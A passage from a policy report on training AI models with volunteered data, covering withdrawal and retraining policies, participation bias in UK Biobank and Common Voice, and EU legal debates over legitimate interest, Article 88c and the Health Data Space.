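### Copies that nobody can recall

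Even a perfect correction fixes only the models that the developer controls. Other companies may have adapted earlier versions and passed them on. Grasshoff and colleagues call these derived models "models in the dark", because companies often know only their immediate suppliers and customers. A donor who asks one company to delete their data may never learn that others have a related model.

Article 19 of the GDPR requires a developer to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL recommends contracts that oblige users to switch to the updated model. Such a contract binds a hospital that has signed it, but not people who downloaded the parameters from a public website. The choir project's published models have the same problem because their open licence is irrevocable.

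Stewards can avoid much of this by keeping models on their own computers and letting others send queries, as Te Hiku Media does with its speech tools. When Te Hiku replaces a model, outside users get the new version. However, scientists cannot inspect or adapt a model they can only query.

### Policies that developers could keep

| Policy | Effect on the current model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
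| Stop future use only | None | People may use the old model for years |
| Leave the record out of the next scheduled training | Replaced by a new version | The donor has to wait |
| Retrain after every request | Replaced quickly | Very expensive for large models |
| Retrain the affected shards | Partly replaced | Weaker model, and many requests hit every shard |
| Approximate unlearning | Changed, without proof of deletion | Others may recover the data |
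| Filter the outputs | None | The data remain in the parameters |

For most donated data, the best compromise is to leave a withdrawn record out of the next scheduled training run. The developer pays for retraining once for all the donors who have left, and the new model's corpus contains none of their records. The CNIL accepts periodic retraining that handles several requests together. Developers normally have one month to respond to a request, plus two more for complex cases. If retraining will take longer, the CNIL suggests using filters.

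If a developer retrains every three months, donors who withdraw wait six weeks on average for a model trained without their data, plus the time needed for training and testing. With yearly retraining, the average wait is six months. If the developer has no plans to retrain, a promise to leave out withdrawn data next time has no effect. A good policy would therefore set a deadline for replacing the model and require everyone to stop using the old version soon afterwards.

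To carry this out, the developer needs a list of the code numbers in each training run and must check it against the steward's withdrawals before the next run. The steward needs to know which developers have the data. Article 20 of the DGA requires recognised data altruism organisations to keep such records, but the Council's May 2026 draft would remove that duty.

If tests show that a model reproduces a donor's medical history, the developer should immediately withdraw the model or block the output, then retrain the model. If nobody can extract the donor's data and the donor simply no longer wants to take part, waiting a few months to retrain does much less harm.

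Donors benefit most from withdrawing before training starts. In June 2025 an Amsterdam court temporarily banned Meta from using one objector's data, mainly because the use would be irreversible, according to Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)*. In its discussion of legitimate interest, the EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on them. A data altruism organisation could give donors 30 days to withdraw after they donate, and further notice before each large training run.

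### What donors should know before they agree

The CNIL requires developers to tell people in advance if their rights over a model will be limited. A consent form that only promises the right to withdraw at any time would mislead many donors, who might expect withdrawal to remove the influence of their data from a trained model.

A clearer consent form would state that withdrawal stops new uses of the record, when the next training run will take place, and how long the current model may stay in use. It would also name the method the developer will use to remove the donor's influence. If that method is approximate unlearning, the form should state that nobody can yet guarantee the result. If the developer uses differential privacy, the form should specify whether the protection covers everything the donor gives or only one passage of text.

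Donors also need to know whether the developer plans to publish the model, since nobody can recall published copies. For a heart disease model, the form might read: "If you leave before 1 March, we will not use your records in the next version. If you leave later, they will stay in that version until we replace it the following year. We will not give copies of the model to anyone else."

If the developer later decides to publish the model, the steward should ask donors again and leave time for retraining before the release, because a withdrawal after that can no longer affect every copy.

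## Do models trained on volunteers' data work for everyone else?

Models trained on volunteers' data often work for other people, but they can fail for groups that rarely volunteer, and collecting more data from the same kinds of people does not solve this. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the people who ignored its invitation, so their records are unreliable for estimating how common an illness is. The records are more reliable for estimating relationships, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, although some relationships appear weaker than they are or even reversed.

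### Why more volunteers may not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for participation bias, in which the error in an average depends on exactly three quantities:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

The error is the volunteers' average minus the whole population's average. The share of the population that takes part is *f*, σ is the outcome's standard deviation (how much it varies between people), and ρ (rho) is the correlation between taking part and the outcome. If ρ is zero, taking part is unrelated to the outcome. If it is negative, people with high values are less likely to take part. The formula follows from algebra, so it holds however people came to take part, as long as their recorded answers are true.

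About 5.5% of the people UK Biobank invited took part, which makes the middle term about 4.15. If ρ is 0.05, which most researchers would consider very small, the error is 0.05 × 4.15, or about 0.21 standard deviations. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of σ/√*n*, which is the same size when *n* is about 23. So 500,000 volunteers estimate that average only as accurately as about 23 people chosen at random. If ρ is 0.005, they estimate it as accurately as about 2,300.

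Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred the pot well, one spoonful is enough, whatever the size of the pot. A volunteer sample is like a spoonful from a pot that nobody has stirred. In Meng's formula, the number of volunteers matters only as a share of the population, so a biobank that recruited 5.5% of a country four times as large would have four times as many volunteers but, with the same ρ, the same error.

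Recruiting more people helps less than recruiting a more representative mix. Doubling UK Biobank's participation rate to 11% would roughly double the size of the equivalent random sample, from 23 people to 49. Halving ρ, the correlation between taking part and the trait being measured, would quadruple the original 23.

Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the volunteers' data alone, because the data contain no one who stayed out. They need an outside source, such as a census or an election result. Meng used the result of the 2016 US presidential election and found a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 2.3 million voters gave an estimate about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample.

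### How UK Biobank's volunteers differ

Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, compared UK Biobank's volunteers with the 9.2 million people invited and with national surveys. The participation rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. It was 9% among people aged 60 or over and 3% among those aged 40 to 44. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of volunteers smoked, compared with 22% nationally. At ages 70 to 74, the volunteers' death rate was 46% below the national rate for men and 56% below it for women.

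Volunteers had less of some diseases than the general population but more diagnosed prostate cancer, probably because health-conscious men are more likely to ask for a test. A model trained on these records to predict prostate cancer would therefore partly learn to predict who gets tested.

The 2011 census makes it possible to work out ρ for UK Biobank. van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, used it to describe people of the right age who lived near the assessment centres. Putting their percentages into the identity gives these results:

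| Characteristic | Eligible population | UK Biobank | ρ | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in an owner-occupied home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 0.089 | 7 people |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 0.044 | 30 |
| Reports poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | −0.041 | 35 |
| Has a degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 0.031 | 60 |
| Female | 50.8% | 54.6% | 0.018 | 173 |

A correlation of 0.05 is therefore realistic for UK Biobank. A researcher who treated the volunteers as a random sample would estimate that 4.4% of people were in poor health, with a margin of error of only 0.06 percentage points, when the true figure was more than twice as high.

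Even a volunteer sample that matched the census would include few people from small groups. Fry and colleagues counted 236 Bangladeshi participants, compared with about 1,600 in a proportional sample. Even 1,600 is very few for a model that forecasts more than 1,000 diseases.

### Who agrees under opt-in and opt-out

Few people accepted UK Biobank's invitation, which required a visit to an assessment centre. Many more agree when researchers only ask to reuse their existing medical records. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of such requests. Of the 72,418 people in the 13 purely opt-in studies, 84% agreed, although the rate ranged from 19% to 99%. In the one purely opt-out study, 96.8% stayed in.

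The 84% consent rate is probably too optimistic for a new scheme. Nearly half of those people were in a US vaccination survey, whose interviewers asked for permission at the end of a phone call that parents had already agreed to. On average, 86% of people consented when researchers asked in person or by phone, compared with 57% when they asked by post.

The best comparison in the review is a South Australian trial of consent to link children's vaccination records with their hospital records. Researchers randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to receive either an opt-in or an opt-out letter. In response, 21% of the opt-in group said yes and 4% of the opt-out group said no, which left 96% of the opt-out group in the study. If the two groups were alike, about three-quarters of the mothers would have done nothing whichever letter they received. The opt-out rate therefore mostly measures silence, which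 the GDPR does not accept as consent.

Opt-out still gives a much less biased sample. With the same ρ, the error in an average would be one-ninth as large at 96% participation as at 21%. In the opt-in group, mothers with a university education were 3.4 times as likely to agree as those who left school by about 16, and mothers in the highest income band were twice as likely as those in the lowest. The opt-out group showed no significant differences by education or income, though with only 25 refusals the trial could have missed some.

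Opt-in consent can also leave out the sickest patients. In a New Zealand breast cancer register covered by de Man and colleagues, the cancer had spread in 13% of patients without recorded consent, compared with 3% of those who consented. Clinicians may never have asked some of the patients without recorded consent, but a model trained only on those who consented would still have had too few examples of advanced disease.

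### When relationships hold and when they fail

Many epidemiologists would reply that matching the population's averages is the wrong test. Fry and colleagues argue that UK Biobank exists to study how exposures such as smoking affect disease, which requires careful measurement and enough smokers and non-smokers, but not the same proportion of smokers as the whole country. They point out that recruiting many people from each ethnic group would allow better comparisons between groups than recruiting a representative, largely white sample.

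There is evidence that findings from volunteers can apply to other people. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank*, a study of what predicts participants' health, cites a comparison of the UK Biobank with 18 studies that had ordinary response rates. Risk factors pointed in the same direction in both, although their strength differed. Agreement on direction would be enough for many medical questions.

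The argument holds when joining the study is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same risk factors. It fails when both the risk factor and the outcome affect who joins. Suppose 5% of 100,000 younger people and 10% of 100,000 older people are in poor health. Among the younger people, 5% of the healthy and 4% of the unhealthy volunteer. Older people have more free time, so 10% of the healthy ones volunteer, but only 3% of the unhealthy ones can manage the journey. The study contains 4,950 younger people, of whom 4.0% are in poor health, and 9,300 older people, of whom 3.2% are. Older people therefore appear healthier than younger people in the study.

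Van Alten and colleagues compared 21 relationships between characteristics such as age, health and employment in UK Biobank and the census, and all 21 differed. In the census, people born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health, but in UK Biobank they were slightly less likely to. People in poor health were also less likely than others to have paid work, by 50 percentage points in the census but only 30 in UK Biobank.

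Relationships found in volunteers' data can also mislead when an exposure affects some people more than others and the volunteers include a different mix of these people than the wider population does. If a drug worked mainly in smokers, a study with too few smokers would underestimate its average benefit. The paper *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* therefore recommends asking whether a result carries over to a particular population instead of whether a sample is representative in general.

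Genetic results held up better, with exceptions. In *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023) repeated genetic analyses of 19 traits after adjusting the volunteer sample to resemble a national health survey. No variant's effect reversed direction. However, of the 1,690 variants, 25% had effects that shrank by at least a fifth, and 17% had effects that grew by at least a fifth. The largest changes were in genetic correlations, which measure how far two traits share genetic influences. The correlation between insomnia and risk-taking rose from 0.02 to 0.31. Only 5 of the 153 correlations changed significantly, so the evidence of distortion is strong for some social and behavioural traits and weak for most of the rest.

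### From relationships to forecasts

Delphi-2M depends on relationships to identify who is at greater risk of an illness, and on averages to estimate how great that risk is.

Its test on Danish records is good evidence that the relationships it learned also hold for people who had not volunteered, because accuracy fell only slightly among them. But the accuracy score measures only whether the model gives higher risks to people who go on to fall ill than to people who don't. Halving every predicted risk would leave the score unchanged. A model trained on volunteers who die at about half the national rate could therefore score well and still greatly underestimate patients' risk of dying.

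Shmatko and colleagues also checked groups within UK Biobank and found that Delphi-2M reproduced the higher number of diagnoses among participants from deprived areas. This check covered only volunteers, and those from deprived areas may have been healthier than their neighbours who didn't volunteer. The developers warn that the model is unreliable after age 80, because UK Biobank has little follow-up data for people that old.

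A developer could correct the overall level of risk by rescaling the forecasts to match national death and disease rates, but that would not correct a wrong relationship between a risk factor and death or disease. Van Alten and colleagues found that inactive volunteers died at 1.34 times the rate of very active ones in the unweighted data. Weighting the data to resemble the population raised the ratio to 2.03. A model trained on the unweighted data could underestimate how dangerous inactivity is, even if its average forecast was right.

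### Missing voices

For speech recognition, the question is whether a system understands people who seldom donate recordings. According to Mozilla, the English part of Common Voice had 99,724 speakers in its March 2026 release, 78% of whom did not give their gender. Of those who described themselves as male or female, 77% were men. Speakers who gave their age as 70 or over recorded about 30 of the 3,766 hours.

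Accents are even less evenly represented. These hours assume that clips average the same length in every group:

| Accent given by the speaker | Hours recorded | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 838 | 10,918 |
| England | 297 | 3,419 |
| India and South Asia | 223 | 3,011 |
| Scotland | 100 | 267 |
| Wales | 4 | 119 |
| West Indies and Bermuda | 2 | 74 |

Nigerian English has no separate entry, although "Other", which makes up 8% of the clips, may include some. The hours of Scottish-accented speech come from so few people that a model could learn their individual voices better than the accent.

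The Pashto data is skewed differently. Jahani and colleagues report that 58% of the clips come from self-described female speakers and 0.3% from self-described male speakers. The other 42% have no stated gender, and when the researchers listened to 300 of those, many voices sounded male. People in their twenties and thirties recorded 79% of the clips, and people over 60 recorded fewer than 0.1%, or about two and a half hours. A few people also did most of the recording. On a scale where 0 means everyone contributed equally and 1 means one person contributed everything, the validated clips scored 0.94.

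In studies comparing men and women, speech recognisers do not always work worst for the group that recorded least. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that most studies find more errors for women, and that some researchers attribute this to a shortage of women's speech in training data. But in the *Finnish Parliament ASR corpus* (2022), women supplied 22% of a 100-hour training set and the system still recognised them better than men. *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) also found that Dutch women were easier to recognise than Dutch men. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) found higher error rates for men, though in some of its analyses the difference could have been due to chance.

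Results by age are just as inconsistent. The Finnish system was more accurate for younger speakers, while the systems in the African American English study generally did worst on the youngest group. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) compares models that write down sounds instead of words, using several collections of speech. It found a significant gap between men and women in only one collection, where the error rate was 6.7 points higher for women. Differences between the collections may matter more than differences between the speakers, according to the paper.

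These results mean that developers can't predict an accuracy gap from speaker counts alone and have to measure it. The most direct test for Common Voice would be to train the same recogniser twice, with and without the older speakers' clips, and compare the errors on speech from older people who had not taken part. The test should also include ordinary conversation, since recognisers generally do better on read speech like Common Voice's.

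### What the remedies achieve

Recruitment can correct the skews that organisers target but leave others in place. *VAANI* (2026) describes a project that recorded 158,441 people across India. Although 53% were women, only about 4% were 60 or older, and most had at least finished secondary school.

Some biobanks, such as the US programme All of Us, recruit extra people from groups that research has neglected. Van Alten and colleagues support this, provided that the recruits are typical of their group and the biobank publishes weights that let researchers restore the true proportions. This oversampling is the only remedy that would give a model enough Bangladeshi histories to learn from, because even a perfectly representative UK Biobank would have had only about 1,600 Bangladeshi participants.

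How organisers ask also makes a difference. In the studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, postal opt-in requests succeeded 76% of the time when researchers sent reminders and 53% when they did not. The two rates come from different studies of different people, so reminders may not explain the whole gap. Payment might also attract people who would not otherwise volunteer, but data altruism organisations can only compensate donors for their costs. They could pay for travel, interpreters or time off work, which would help people deterred by those costs.

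Weighting makes the existing data resemble the population. Researchers estimate how likely each kind of person was to join, then give more weight to people from groups that were less likely to. If 2% of one group and 10% of another took part, each person from the first counts five times as much. Van Alten and colleagues estimated these chances from characteristics such as education, housing, health and region, and made their weights available to UK Biobank's users. On average, the weights removed 87% of the bias from relationships between yes-or-no characteristics. The figure was 69% when the team left out the two characteristics being compared to test how well the method would work for things the census had not measured.

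Weighting reduces precision because the results depend more on fewer people. The weighted UK Biobank is as precise as a random sample of about 157,000, or 32% of its actual size. Some bias also remains, since weighting raised the estimated share of people in poor health from 4.4% to 8.5%, while the true figure is 9.3%. With this bias counted using Meng's identity, the equivalent random sample is about 1,300 people, up from 35 before weighting but far below 157,000.

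A developer can use the same weights in training, so that mistakes about under-represented people count for more. This works only if the corpus contains enough data from those people. Counting 236 histories seven times each adds no examples of a disease that none of the 236 people had. Weighting also requires donors to state their characteristics, and most English speakers on Common Voice do not. *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (2026), on software that listens for a spoken wake-up phrase, tests training methods that do not need this information. Developers would still need it for the test data to find out whether the methods had worked.

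Supplementary data can fill particular gaps. Te Hiku Media's extra recordings did so for northern Māori pronunciation because its specialists knew exactly which words the model got wrong. Adding hospital or registry records to a donated health corpus could fill gaps too, but the corpus would no longer be fully consented unless the patients in those records had also agreed.

The supplement can be small. Meng shows that when researchers combine sources to estimate an average, a small high-quality sample deserves far more weight than its size suggests. Data from a few thousand people chosen at random could correct the level of risk in a model that learned its relationships from 500,000 volunteers. Some of the people chosen would refuse. The Health Survey for England, which other researchers have used to correct UK Biobank, had an average response rate of about 68%.

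A small sample is also the best way to test a model. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record about 26,500 voice commands and to state their age, gender, ethnicity, region and whether they were native speakers. A data altruism organisation could not pay its donors like this, but it could recruit a similar number of people through community groups and keep their recordings out of the training data. If a developer measures accuracy only on volunteers, the average is skewed by who chose to take part.

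### Data that nobody volunteered

Training data collected without volunteers can also be skewed. *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates* (2023) examined a collection of Indian online lectures in which about 95% of the speakers were men, although women held about 20% of teaching posts at India's leading public institutes. About 73% of the speakers also came from the caste category that has no reserved places in public education and jobs. Collecting more hours from the same source would not change those proportions.

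Clinical records cover only people who saw a doctor, and they depend on which doctors sent in their records. Shmatko and colleagues found that these gaps affected Delphi-2M's predictions. It predicted diseases that appear only in hospital records about ten times as often for people whose files already included other hospital records. Some of the difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but some reflects gaps in the files. A hospital that trained a model on its own patients' records without asking them would have a similar problem.

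A fair test compares a volunteer corpus with the data a developer would otherwise use. Common Voice's English speakers appear to include a smaller share of men than the Indian lecturers do, although the two groups come from different countries and most Common Voice speakers did not state their gender. Volunteer data clearly do worse than a national register like Denmark's, but few countries have such a register and its data do not come with individual consent. Volunteer projects have an advantage over scraping because their organisers can ask donors who they are and then look for people from missing groups.

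### Do withdrawals make the skew worse?

Too few people have withdrawn from UK Biobank to change the overall makeup of its data much. Even if all 158 people who confirmed their withdrawal after the attempted sale of its data had been in poor health, the share of participants in poor health would have fallen by only about 0.03 percentage points, compared with an existing gap of 4.9 points. A few years earlier, Schoeler and colleagues had to exclude 161 of more than 502,000 participants because they had withdrawn.

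Small groups are more vulnerable to withdrawals. If a news story upset one community and 20 of the 236 Bangladeshi participants left, the training data would lose 8% of the histories from a group that was already poorly represented. Donors may also leave for reasons related to their health, for example if people with a stigmatised illness worry more about leaks.

Far more people stop taking part without formally withdrawing. UK Biobank has invited participants back for scans and sent them optional questionnaires, and *Genetic predictors of participation in optional components of UK Biobank* reports that a wide range of personal traits affects who responds. The scanning programme aims to reach 100,000 people, about 1% of those originally invited. A model trained on the scans learns from people who volunteered twice, which is why *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the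 UK Biobank* treats the scanned group as a separate source of bias.

Asking every participant for new consent to AI training would have a similar effect. The South Australian trial suggests that the people who agreed would be better educated and better off than those who did not reply. Before each training run, a steward could limit the bias by comparing the people who leave or do not reply with those who remain, then adjusting the weights given to the remaining people's data. It would have to record the totals before deleting anyone's data, because afterwards it could not tell who was missing.

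## Would developers use donated data if the law did not require consent?

EU law already lets developers train on most personal data without consent, and the Digital Omnibus would make that permission more secure. Developers would therefore use donated data mainly when it offers something they cannot get elsewhere, such as unpublished recordings or sensitive information they deliberately seek. Health data used to be the clearest case for donation, but a new EU law will let developers apply for the records of everyone who has not opted out.

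### How companies justify training today

A company that trains a model on personal data in the EU usually relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis. The EDPB's opinion on AI models, adopted in December 2024, applies a three-step test to this basis. Suppose a company wants to train a customer-service chatbot on posts from public forums. Its interest must be lawful, real and precisely described. Helping customers would probably qualify, since one of the EDPB's examples is a chatbot that assists users.

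The company must also need the personal data. If it could build an equally good chatbot from fewer posts, or from posts without names, it would fail this step. A developer that scraped Pashto recordings from social media might struggle to show it needed them when Common Voice offers nearly 2,800 hours donated by volunteers. The same argument would not work against the developer of a large language model, because donors have never supplied nearly enough text.

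Finally, the company must weigh its interest against the rights of the people in the posts. The EDPB considers what those people could reasonably expect, which depends on whether they made the posts public, where they wrote them and whether they have any relationship with the company. A line in a privacy policy may not be enough to create that expectation. The company can strengthen its case by removing identifying details, respecting websites' blocks on crawlers, or letting people object before training without giving a reason.

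People can also object under Article 21 of the GDPR, but this right is weaker than an ordinary opt-out because they must give reasons relating to their own situation and the company can sometimes refuse.

### The Cologne ruling

In spring 2025 Meta announced that it would train its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, starting on 27 May. A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to block the plan, and the court refused on 23 May.

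The court accepted that training AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it. In weighing that interest against users' rights, it gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public posts and remove details such as names and email addresses. Meta had also told users about its plans, and they could object or make their posts private. The court recognised that some posts would contain sensitive information about other people, but held that the GDPR's ban on using such information would apply only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove it.

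The Cologne ruling came in urgent proceedings after a brief examination, so other courts may decide differently. The Amsterdam court that protected a single objector ruled a few weeks later. The Cologne court also relied on Meta's contact with its users. A company that scrapes a forum it does not run cannot notify the people who posted there, and many of them will never learn that they could object.

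Much of the supervision takes place outside the courts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees Meta and many other American technology companies in the EU. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 and treats legal basis and the right to object as separate topics, alongside transparency, data minimisation and children.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

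The European Commission proposed a new Article 88c for the GDPR. It would let companies rely on legitimate interests, "where appropriate", to use personal data they need to develop or operate an AI system or model. This would not apply where another law explicitly requires consent, or where the person's rights outweigh the company's interest, "in particular where the data subject is a child".

Article 88c would mainly confirm that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, which the EDPB and the Cologne court had already accepted. Recital 30 of the proposal keeps all the other conditions of legitimate interest, so a company would still have to pass the rest of the three-step test by showing that it needed the data and that people's rights did not outweigh its interest.

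Recital 31 could have more influence on the weighing of interests. Under it, companies and regulators should consider whether the training benefits society, for example by reducing bias or making a service more accessible. They should also consider what people expect and whether the company respects technical signals against AI training.

The Council's version, Article 88bis, keeps the main idea but drops some of the detail. The Council column draws on accounts by KIberblick and the privacy organisation noyb.

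| | Commission, Article 88c | Council, Article 88bis |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest |
| Weighing against people's rights | Required | Required |
| Right to object | Unconditional | Article 21, so companies can sometimes refuse |
| Children | Mentioned in the clause | Left to the general rule on legitimate interest |
| Safeguards | Minimisation, transparency, protection of data left in the model | General duty to have safeguards |

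The change to the right to object matters most to people who do not want to take part. Under the Commission's text, a woman could have her old forum posts left out just by asking, but under the Council's text she might have to explain why her situation was unusual, and the company could still refuse.

Both versions make an exception to the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data, such as health records, but only for data that ends up in a corpus unintentionally. A presidency note from the Council of the EU describes the exception as intended for cases where the developer did not set out to use sensitive data. The developer must delete such data on finding it or, if that would take disproportionate effort, prevent the model from revealing it.

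The exception does not cover developers who need sensitive data. Under Recital 33 of the Commission's proposal, they would have to rely on the GDPR's existing exceptions, which include explicit consent. A company could therefore keep a stray remark about someone's diabetes in a chatbot's training data if removing it was too difficult, but it could not use the exception to collect diabetes records for a model that predicts the disease. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a separate proposal, Article 4a of the AI Act, that would let developers use sensitive data on purpose to detect and correct bias.

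The Commission also wanted to define scientific research broadly enough to include work with a commercial aim, and to treat such research as a legitimate interest. This could help companies that develop new methods, but the GDPR's separate conditions for health data would still apply.

### How the Council changed its mind

In April 2026 the member states rejected the Commission's clause, a position that lasted about five months. Agence Europe reported the rejection in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The clause was still missing in June, when Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the governments for moving reforms into recitals and EDPB guidance, which do not bind companies and courts as the articles of a law do.

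The Irish presidency of the Council brought the clause back in September as Article 88bis. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, a draft of 2 October added the right to object, which several countries had requested. Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify using real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology.

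Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position that the governments agreed on 21 October (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany had pressed for looser data protection rules, and its complaints included weak protection for trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote was not a defence of consent.

The two members of the European Parliament leading work on the Omnibus disagree about the clause. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection and doubts that weakening it would make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, from the centre-right European People's Party, supports wider use of data. Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027.

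### The case for the clause

Supporters of Article 88c argue that companies need certainty. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, but regulators and courts may disagree about whether to accept their reasoning. EAIF (2026) welcomes the article as a clarification that keeps the weighing of interests and adds safeguards. Ireland's trade minister, Helen McEntee, described the Council's wider agreement as simplification that maintains high standards of privacy, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

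Salla argues on economic grounds that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Salla also wants European data included in trade talks with the United States, so that American companies at least pay for it. Governments and companies would agree on any such payment, and the people whose data is used might not be asked for consent or receive any of the money.

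Legal certainty is a good reason to have a clause on AI, but it does not justify giving the Council's clause a weaker right to object than the Commission's. A company that must honour every objection knows exactly what to do, whereas under Article 21 it must decide whether each person's reasons are good enough, and a regulator may later disagree.

### Objections from noyb, Korff and others

The Austrian organisation noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, is the clause's most prominent opponent. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the Council's text would legalise almost any use of personal data in connection with AI. This would include data about people who have never used an AI company's products, and messages they wrote decades ago.

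Training would not automatically become lawful, because the Commission's text requires companies to weigh people's rights, and KIberblick reports that the Council's does too. But noyb is right that the Council's safeguards add little for people whose data a company uses on the ground of legitimate interest. Those people already have the right to object, and companies already have a duty to protect their data. noyb is also right that the clause is broad. It covers operating AI systems as well as training them, so a company could cite it for a product in which AI plays only a small part.

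noyb's economic argument answers Salla directly. Most European companies have neither the data nor the money of their American rivals, so a general permission would help the companies that already hold the most data. This is plausible for social media posts. It is less convincing for web text, which a European developer can collect too, as the Swiss team behind Apertus did.

Teachers' unions have made a similar objection about schools. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a response to the September draft, ETUCE warns that companies selling classroom software could train AI on pupils' records. It also complains that the Council removed an exclusion for children. The Commission's clause contained no such exclusion, only a reminder to weigh children's rights heavily, which the GDPR's general rule on legitimate interest also includes.

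Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, objects to the wider direction of the reforms. In a paper commissioned by the Swedish law firm Lawgent, he welcomes the withdrawal of the plan to narrow the definition of personal data but warns of attempts to revive it, according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026). He argues that such a change would fundamentally undermine data protection and breach the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Other proposals would weaken people's rights to information, to object and to an effective remedy.

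The Council's rules on pseudonymised data give Korff's warning some support. Under a new Article 25a, coded records would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone in them, according to KIberblick. A developer could then receive coded patient records, whether donated or not, and owe the patients nothing under the GDPR unless it passed the records to someone who could identify the patients. The patients would have to rely on the steward's contract with the developer.

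European data protection authorities see no need for the clause, but if it stays, they want clear rules on weighing interests, more transparency and a clear right to object, according to the summary of their February 2026 joint opinion in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

### What Europeans told YouGov

In a YouGov poll in six EU countries, 73% to 87% of respondents, depending on the country, opposed technology companies training AI on personal data without asking first, even if people could opt out later. Between 52% and 72% did not trust companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI to protect their data when developing AI. YouGov surveyed between 1,002 and 1,123 adults online in each country from 11 to 18 November 2026.

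People vs Big Tech, a campaign group that opposes the clause, commissioned the poll. Palstra (2026), in *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*, published the results on the day the group and its allies protested in Brussels. A commissioning group can influence a result through its choice of questions, and this question did not mention any benefit from training. But wording alone is unlikely to explain such wide margins, and samples of about 1,000 normally have a margin of error of around three percentage points.

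The poll is weaker evidence about donation. Someone can oppose Meta's use of their photos and still give scans to a hospital, and respondents were asked about technology companies, not about universities or health services. The poll also does not show how many people would object in practice, since most people in the South Australian trial of consent letters did not reply.

Some professionals share the public's doubts. In a survey of 114 senior compliance staff in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations develop AI with personal data without consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). These staff advise companies on following the rules, so their opposition suggests that even within business, not everyone wants the change.

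### Health records without donors

Article 88c would not give medical developers the records they need, but the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, will. It will require hospitals, registries and many other holders of health data to make the data available for research and certain other purposes, including training and testing AI. Most of these rules apply from March 2029.

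A developer will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. The body will check the purpose and give the developer access to coded or anonymised records inside a secure processing environment. The developer can take out only results that contain no personal data, so it may have to show that a trained model does not contain patients' data. Nobody may use the records to set insurance premiums, make decisions that harm the people the records describe, or target advertising at those people.

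Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse that choice. Opting out affects only permits issued afterwards, so a developer who already has a permit can keep using the records. Member states may pass laws that override the opt-out for some important public purposes.

For developers, the biggest difference between data altruism and the Health Data Space is that data altruism depends on each donor's consent. The Health Data Space regulation itself provides the exception to the ban on using health data, and the developer can rely on legitimate interest or a public task as the legal basis for processing the data. A developer with a permit for ten million records would have little reason to look for 10,000 donors with the same kind of record.

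Researchers from University College London and King's College London have already trained a model at this scale, called Foresight, which predicts patients' future medical events much as Delphi-2M does. They used records of about 57 million people, with identifying details removed, inside NHS England's secure data environment. That is more than 100 times as many people as in UK Biobank. A disease that affects one person in 50,000 would appear in the records of about 1,140 people, compared with about ten in UK Biobank.

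In 2025 doctors' representatives objected that general practices had supplied records for COVID-19 research without knowing that researchers would use them to train Foresight. NHS England paused the project that June. The patients had not chosen to take part, and the national opt-out did not cover the records because identifying details had been removed. Foresight shows that a health service can assemble a corpus that no donation campaign could match, but can lose the cooperation of the doctors who supply the records.

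### Is opting out fairer than opting in?

The best argument for an opt-out is that patients benefit from models and treatments that researchers developed with earlier patients' data, so it seems fair for everyone to contribute unless they object. A system that relies on volunteers collects data from only a minority, and it serves that minority best because richer and healthier people are more likely to join. An opt-out would also include people who would have agreed but never filled in the form.

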